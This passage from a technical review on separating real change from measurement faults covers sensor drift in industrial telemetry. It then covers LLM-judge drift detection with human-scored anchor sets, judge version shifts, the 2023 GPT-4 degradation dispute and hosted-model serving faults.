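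A fault shared by several sensors does not follow this pattern. In a separate experiment, Hinder and colleagues disturbed between one and five columns in seven benchmark datasets and scored how well the method ranked the disturbed columns above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a small neural network and the disturbed columns set to zero, the score fell from 0.95 for one disturbed column to 0.77 for five. A failed transmitter that serves five pressure sensors would therefore be harder to locate and look more like a leak.

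A leak can also look like a sensor fault. Vaquet and colleagues argue that a leak's effect fades with distance, and they use the same importance ranking to find leaks. A high rank therefore shows where a change occurred, but not whether the pipe or the sensor changed. Where sensors are far apart, a small leak could noticeably affect only the closest one, and someone then has to take a second gauge to the site to find out which changed.

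Slow calibration loss makes it hard to choose a period for this method. Over a few weeks, the sensor's readings change too little to help much in predicting the date. Over a year, they change enough, but demand also varies with the seasons, so every sensor's readings begin to help predict the date.

### A direct test from 2026

*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) is the closest recent test of separating real change from monitor faults. It covers real changes in the process, failing instruments, and values that software corrupted on the way from the instrument to the monitor. The last two are monitor faults, but a failing instrument needs a technician and a corrupted value needs a software repair.

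The program first learns each signal's normal noise level. When one of its detectors fires, it collects 40 more samples and then applies fixed rules. For example, a value that repeats exactly suggests a stuck instrument, while an exact copy of an earlier stretch of data suggests a fault in the data path. If no rule identifies the cause, the program can return "undetermined".

One rule uses a physical limit to identify some measurement faults from a single series, despite the argument that the series alone can't identify the cause of a change. Suppose a pump can change the level in a tank by at most ρ between samples. A step of size a that takes m samples can then be real only if |a| ≤ mρ. A larger step must come from the measurement. The program correctly attributed 99.1% of sudden instrument offsets with this rule and none without it.

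Small steps are ambiguous because the pump could also have produced them. When the offset was twice the noise level, the program correctly attributed 24% of the detected steps to the instrument in a simulated tank and 12% in a simulated heated vessel. When the offset was five times the noise level, the program was right at least 97% of the time.

The physical limit doesn't help with gradual changes. Of 207 instrument drifts that the program detected from one signal, it attributed two to the instrument, 176 to the process and one to the data path, and classified 28 as undetermined. Klymenko then added a second signal that measures how fast the level is changing, as a flow meter might. Adding up those rates gives the change in level without using the level sensor. If the tank is filling, this sum agrees with the sensor's reading. If the sensor drifts, the gap between them grows in proportion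 to time, whereas random errors in the sum grow only with the square root of time. With the second signal, the program attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts to the instrument.

| Test | Events detected | Cause correct, of those detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,942 events in simulated signals, one signal | 96.3% | 91.2% | 0.22 |
| 2,040 events inserted into recorded signals, one signal | 80.8% | 84.5% | 3.6 |

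With the rate signal, the share of correct causes in the simulated data rose to 99.0%. No rate signal was available for the recorded data, which came from a laboratory rig that circulates water. The recorded signals sometimes changed faster than the limit Klymenko had declared for them, so the program wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 real level shifts it detected to the instrument. The weakness of the physical limit is that someone has to know it, and if it is set too low, the program classifies real changes as sensor faults.

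The rig's own dataset also contains anomalies that experimenters caused by adjusting valves and pumps. The program detected them in 32 of 33 experiments, but with 46 false alarms an hour, compared with 11 for a much simpler method. The dataset labels the anomalies but not their causes, so it can't be used to score the diagnoses.

Klymenko's results support the approach of Hindy and colleagues, who also relied on a second measurement, but the test conditions favoured the method. One person designed both the method and the benchmark, and the rate signal never failed in the simulations.

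### Evidence from machines in service

None of the faults scored in these tests occurred in service. The ship-motor study comes closest, with real drift and a simulated fault modelled on one real incident.

Older field data suggests the task is harder outside the laboratory. For *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021), four experts marked periods of drift in three years of data from 98 wind turbines. They looked at residuals of the turbines' power output and could record possible causes, such as a badly calibrated sensor or a maintenance job. When ten standard drift detectors ran on the same data, between 26% and 57% of their alarms matched a period the experts had marked. The most precise detector found only 32% of those periods.

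Martinez and colleagues scored whether the detectors found drift, but did not test whether a program could identify its cause. The labels are also uncertain because the experts assigned them by looking at the residual. The researchers planned to add maintenance records later. Like Tveten and Stakkeland, they consider duration critical for telling a fault from drift.

*TARD* (2025) uses data from two real facilities that handle mixed flows, such as liquid and gas. It treats operating settings separately from sensor measurements and reports better fault detection under changing conditions than other adaptation methods. But the task was to tell abnormal operation from normal, which doesn't show whether a sensor or the process is at fault.

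For bridges and buildings, *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) combines changing weather and use, structural damage and sensor faults in one labelled dataset. The earlier simulated data it reviews lacks this combination, but the new dataset is also synthetic. The work of 2025 and 2026 therefore confirms that sensor faults can be told apart from real change when the faults are simulated or inserted, but not yet when sensors fail on their own in working machines.

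### Slow calibration loss

A sensor that loses calibration slowly can pass every test described so far. Suppose thermometer C reads 0.01° higher each day. Its difference from A and B takes about 85 days to reach the limit of 0.85°. If the monitor recalculates the normal difference each month, it never measures more than about 0.3° of drift, and no alarm sounds. If all three thermometers are the same model and drift at the same rate, their differences stay near zero even over the long term.

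Klymenko's second signal has a similar limitation when a sensor drifts slowly. The filter that compares the two signals gradually discounts old data, over about 200 samples, so that small errors in the rate signal don't accumulate. By the filter's equation, a level sensor drifting by β per sample ends up about 199β away from the filter's estimate and stays there. The program reports a sensor fault only if this gap exceeds 2.5 times the noise. In the simulated tank, where the noise is 0.5 cm and a reading arrives every second, the sensor would have to drift by more than about 23 cm an hour to be flagged. The drifts in the benchmark were 36 to 144 cm an hour. A real gauge that loses a centimetre a month drifts about 16,000 times too slowly for the filter to detect.

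The usual remedy for a sensor fault is recalibration, in which a technician compares the sensor's reading with a known value. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model's error rate rises gradually after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibration reveals a constant offset in the new sensor, and correcting it restores the original residuals without any change to the model. The correction also tests the diagnosis, because it would not have restored the residuals if the model had been at fault.

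Because recalibrating every sensor often is expensive, *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) sets each sensor's calibration interval according to how uncertain its corrected readings have become. Correcting the drift mathematically had already reduced the mean squared error across a sensor network, and adjusting the intervals lowered it by a further 11.4%. The paper also distinguishes changes in the sensor itself from the influence of surrounding conditions it isn't meant to measure, such as humidity on a gas sensor. That influence is especially easy to misread because the false reading coincides with a real change in the weather.

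Field data for checking these methods is becoming available. The dataset in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) has six months of readings from cheap air sensors at five indoor locations, each beside a reference instrument, and a record of when doors and windows opened or closed. Opening a window should change the readings of both instruments, while aging in the cheap sensor should change only its own. The dataset is meant for testing how well calibration holds up over time and in new places, but researchers could also use it to score a program's diagnoses against known causes. For a judge, the counterpart of the reference instrument is a set of replies that people have already scored.

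## Changed judges and changed models in language-model monitoring

A company can have people score some replies once, then check a judge against those scores by repeatedly sending it the same replies. The replies and their fixed human scores are called an anchor set. Li pairs an anchor set with a monitor on the live product and combines their alarms into a verdict. The verdict is "system" if the product seems to have changed, "judge" if the judge seems to have changed, and "none" if neither alarm has fired.

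### Two tests and a rule

The main monitor uses two judges to check the live product. A cheap judge scores every reply, and a strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random 30% of them. The monitor uses the differences between the two scores on that 30% to correct the cheap judge's errors.

It then sorts the scores into 30 cells, one for each combination of six topics and five scoring criteria, such as correctness. In each cell, a betting test of the kind described earlier checks whether the strong judge's mean has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Li allows a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm and divides it among the cells, so the alarm sounds when the money in any cell reaches 300 times its starting value. When Li instead pooled the topics, a mild decline in one topic never raised an alarm.

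The anchor test watches the judge. It uses 200 anchors, and after every fifth live reply the program draws one at random and sends it to the strong judge. It then calculates the gap

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2,

which always lies between 0 and 1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all 200 anchors, and their average gap becomes the baseline g₀. For each criterion, one gambler bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. Each anchor multiplies the first gambler's money by

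1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier anchors only. If the judge has not changed, g averages g₀ and the game is fair. With ten gamblers and a 10% allowance, the alarm sounds when one of them reaches 100 times the starting money.

Suppose the judge becomes 0.10 stricter, which lowers every g by 0.05. With λ = 1 and no other variation, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.05. The money reaches 100 after 95 anchors, and 475 live replies pass in that time.

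As with the reference items described earlier, a change in the product can't affect g, which depends only on the anchor texts, their human labels and the current judge. If only the product has changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

A change in the judge affects both tests, since the same judge scores the live replies. A stricter judge makes a healthy product look worse, and the main alarm may sound before the anchor alarm. Li's rule allows for this with a guard window of W live replies:

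- "Judge" if the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or no more than W replies after it.
- "System" if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W replies.

A judge change leads to a mistaken "system" verdict when the main alarm sounds more than W replies before the anchor alarm, or when only the main alarm sounds. If neither sounds, the verdict is "none" and the team misses the change. A more sensitive main monitor makes a mistaken "system" verdict more likely, unless the team also re-scores anchors more often or widens the window. With 200 anchors and a stricter scoring prompt, the typical wait for the anchor alarm on one dataset was 830 replies when the program re-scored an anchor after every 20 replies, and 430 when it did so after every five. A larger anchor set should help mainly by representing the live replies better. Li expects it to speed up detection,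 but the number of anchor scores depends only on how often the program re-scores an anchor.

### What the experiments found

Li took 1,498 items from each of two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). For each condition, Li simulated 60 random streams of 1,200 items each, with any change starting at item 300.

One of the two real judge changes replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by up to 0.07. The other kept the same model but used a new prompt with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

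| What changed | Verdict counted as correct | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model replaced | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50 | Judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The abstract gives the best TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs. The 60 of 60 figure may also be slightly too high. In a comparison of detection methods, Li reports 97%, or 58 of 60, for the same anchor test, apparently because two of its alarms came before the change.

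The method failed when there were too few anchors and they were re-scored too rarely. Li simulated a judge that had become 0.25 stricter, using 50 anchors and re-scoring one after every 20 replies. The verdict was "system" in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. The product was healthy in 48 of those HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of those TL;DR runs, so a team acting on the verdict would have rolled it back unnecessarily. In the other "system" runs, the product had declined, but the verdict did not show that the judge had changed too.

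Li also ran a rolling z-test on the same anchor scores, repeating it at the 5% level after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. A Page-Hinkley detector with a carefully tuned limit kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected the replaced model in only 8% and 40% of runs.

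At Li's prices and with replies as short as Li's, the support company would pay about $9.75 a day to monitor 10,000 conversations this way, compared with $15.60 to have the strong judge score them all. The anchor calls account for $3.12 of the $9.75. Paying people to label 200 anchors would probably be the larger expense at first.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

This is a single-author preprint, and Li built the streams by drawing from stored scores. The sixty streams show how much the result depends on the random draw, but they contain only one model replacement and one new prompt per dataset, so they can't show how often the method would succeed on other judge changes.

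The replaced model was also an easy test of the verdict, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge can't set it off. Li acknowledges that this partly explains why no run ended in a "system" verdict. The stricter prompt is the real test of whether the method can separate the causes.

Even there, half of the 120 runs contained a real decline in the product as well as the new prompt. Li counts "judge" as correct in those runs because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. In 53 of the 110 successes on HelpSteer2, the product had also gotten worse, but the verdict did not show this. The rule also sets no limit on how long before a product alarm the anchor alarm may come, so after any anchor alarm, even a false one, every later product alarm gets the verdict "judge" until someone resets the monitor.

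After a "judge" verdict, the team should therefore set a new baseline and restart the main monitor. The baseline should come from the current judge's scores for replies from a known healthy period, so that it doesn't include a real decline.

A verdict of "none" is weak evidence that the product is healthy. The monitor missed 17 of the 60 declines on HelpSteer2 and labelled another two "judge". That test covered one topic and one criterion. Across 28 combinations of topic and criterion, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. It was near zero for complexity, verbosity, and for every criterion on mathematical questions.

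Li proves a limit on how often the method blames the judge for a change in the product. Li concludes that the method also guarantees a limit on the opposite error, blaming the product for a change in the judge, but the proofs don't establish this. The runs with too few anchors show how common that error can be.

Using stored scores also made the baseline exact. In the simulation, an unchanged judge gives an anchor the same score every time, whereas a live judge's scores may vary from call to call. Because the anchor test has no tolerance, even a small error in a baseline taken from a single pass would eventually raise a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error, and a small tolerance would allow for the rest. The team should also make sure that these calls bypass any cache, since the program sends the same texts repeatedly and a cache could return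 old scores.

Finally, human labels can become outdated. When the support company cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, an anchor reply that promises a refund after three weeks becomes wrong but is still labelled correct. A judge given the new policy will correctly mark that reply down, which may set off the anchor alarm. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The company should also relabel them as soon as its policy changes.

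### Other tests of anchors

Several studies have since changed judges on purpose and measured the effect on fixed items, although none tested Li's verdict rule. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Severity changed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A monitor that re-scored 20 essays detected four of the five changes, each with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

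Twenty essays may have been enough partly because the comparison was paired. Sunkavalli's monitor compares two scores for the same essay, so differences between essays cancel. Li's test compares each anchor's gap with the average gap, so an anchor that the judge has always overrated adds noise. If a team stored the old judge's score for every anchor, it could bet on the paired difference. It could then detect the change without human labels, and would need them only to find out which judge is closer to human opinion. Some of Sunkavalli's changes were also large, and a single comparison needs less evidence than a test that runs continuously.

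Sunkavalli also sent 12 fixed essays to every model at three points in the study to catch silent changes. These checks revealed that a provider had withdrawn access to one model, which any failed request would have shown. Whether they can catch a silent change remains untested in this study. Like Li's paper, this is a single-author preprint.

A change measured on anchors can differ from the change on live data. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three upgrades of open models used to score 348 machine-learning research proposals. They chose 48 of the proposals as anchors, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones. The table gives the average shift in standard deviations.

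| Upgrade | On the anchors | On other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, within the range of chance |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |

For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift by 0.19 standard deviations. The support assistant's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, so an error of that size would be 0.038 points, nearly all of the fall from 0.82 to 0.78. Anchors are therefore better for detecting a change than for correcting scores. If the old judge is still available, scoring a random sample of live replies with both judges gives a safer correction.

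The Mistral upgrade moved the average score, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. In the top 30%, 59% of the proposals changed. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, but its scores hardly reflected them. Li's anchor test would probably have caught this change because the mean moved, but subtracting the shift would not restore the lost distinctions. When the same two versions scored 48 pieces of code review, the newer version's scores still separated good from bad, so a company should draw its anchors from its own work.

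Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new judge goes into use. It first checks whether the scores have bunched together, in which case the judge should stay out of use. It then checks whether the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, in which case the old items need re-scoring. Finally, it checks whether only the average has moved, in which case the judge needs only recalibration. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the same thresholds, kept fixed, then gave matching diagnoses for two later pairs of hosted models.

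Li's data supports checking more than the mean. On HelpSteer2, the replacement judge raised verbosity scores by only 0.07 on average, but its scores correlated at just 0.46 with the old judge's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also warns against averaging several answers from one judge as a remedy, because the extra answers add little when their errors are correlated.

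### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Anchors don't help when the measuring chain stays the same but measures the wrong thing. In July 2023, many users believed that ChatGPT had gotten worse, and a preprint, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), seemed to confirm it. The preprint compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. According to the abstract of the preprint's first version, as quoted by Futurism, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

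Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version actually checked whether the numbers were prime.

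Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revised preprint of October 2023. These are the results for GPT-4, with the separate rates calculated from their breakdown of the answers.

| Numbers tested | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version's revised result of 70.4% on composites is compatible with the critics' explanation, although it doesn't prove it, because the two sets of composites differ. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5 and can be recognized as composite from the last digit. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 67% on that set.

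The model's behaviour had changed. Although it was prompted to think step by step, its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

The critics also objected to how code was scored. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a success only if an online testing site accepted the reply exactly as GPT-4 wrote it. The share of successes fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When they removed everything that wasn't code, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

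This is a decline for software that runs the reply directly, because the software stops working, but a person who copies the code out of a chat window gets better code. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that the model's capabilities had degraded, but they agreed that changes in behaviour can break products built on it.

The scoring program did not change between March and June, so re-scoring a set of March replies would have given the same results. Re-scoring would have revealed the problem only if the set had included some June replies that people had marked as correct. A team should therefore add recent replies to its anchors whenever the product's model changes, and check whether people and the judge still agree on them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in a later summary of the dispute, ask whether such a measurement reflects the model or only the prompt. Trying several wordings of each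 test question would help answer that.

### Serving faults that evaluations missed

A hosted model can also give worse answers because of the servers and software that run it. All three faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were of this kind. The routing error mentioned earlier began on 5 August. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made improbable characters likely, so Thai or Chinese text could appear in an answer to an English question. The compiler bug affected the step that picks out the most probable next words, sometimes dropping the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

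Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the final answer may miss it. The evaluations were also noisy. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes.

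An average can easily hide such a fault. If the routing error lowered the score of each affected reply from the support assistant by 0.20, the mean would fall by 0.0016 at the initial rate of 0.8%. The team would need about 140,000 scored conversations for that drop to equal three standard errors. At the peak rate of 16%, the mean would fall by 0.032, which the team could detect with 500 scores.

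The harm was spread unevenly, which those percentages don't show. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Scores grouped by user or by server would therefore show the fault more clearly than a mean over all requests. A data assertion on each reply could catch the stray characters without any averaging. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

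The same faults can affect a judge, because it is usually a hosted model too. If the judge scores live replies on a faulty server and anchors on a healthy one, the anchor test will show no change. The anchor calls should match the live judge calls in route, length and time of day.

In the Claude Code incident of March and April 2026, described earlier, the faults were in the product. Anthropic found that the interface through which other companies call the model was unaffected, so fixed test prompts sent through it would not have revealed the faults. The instruction to keep answers short had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

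InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms she reported broadly match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm everything in her audit. A precedence rule, such as "no edit to a file before the agent has read it", could track that kind of shift from the tool calls, without a judge.
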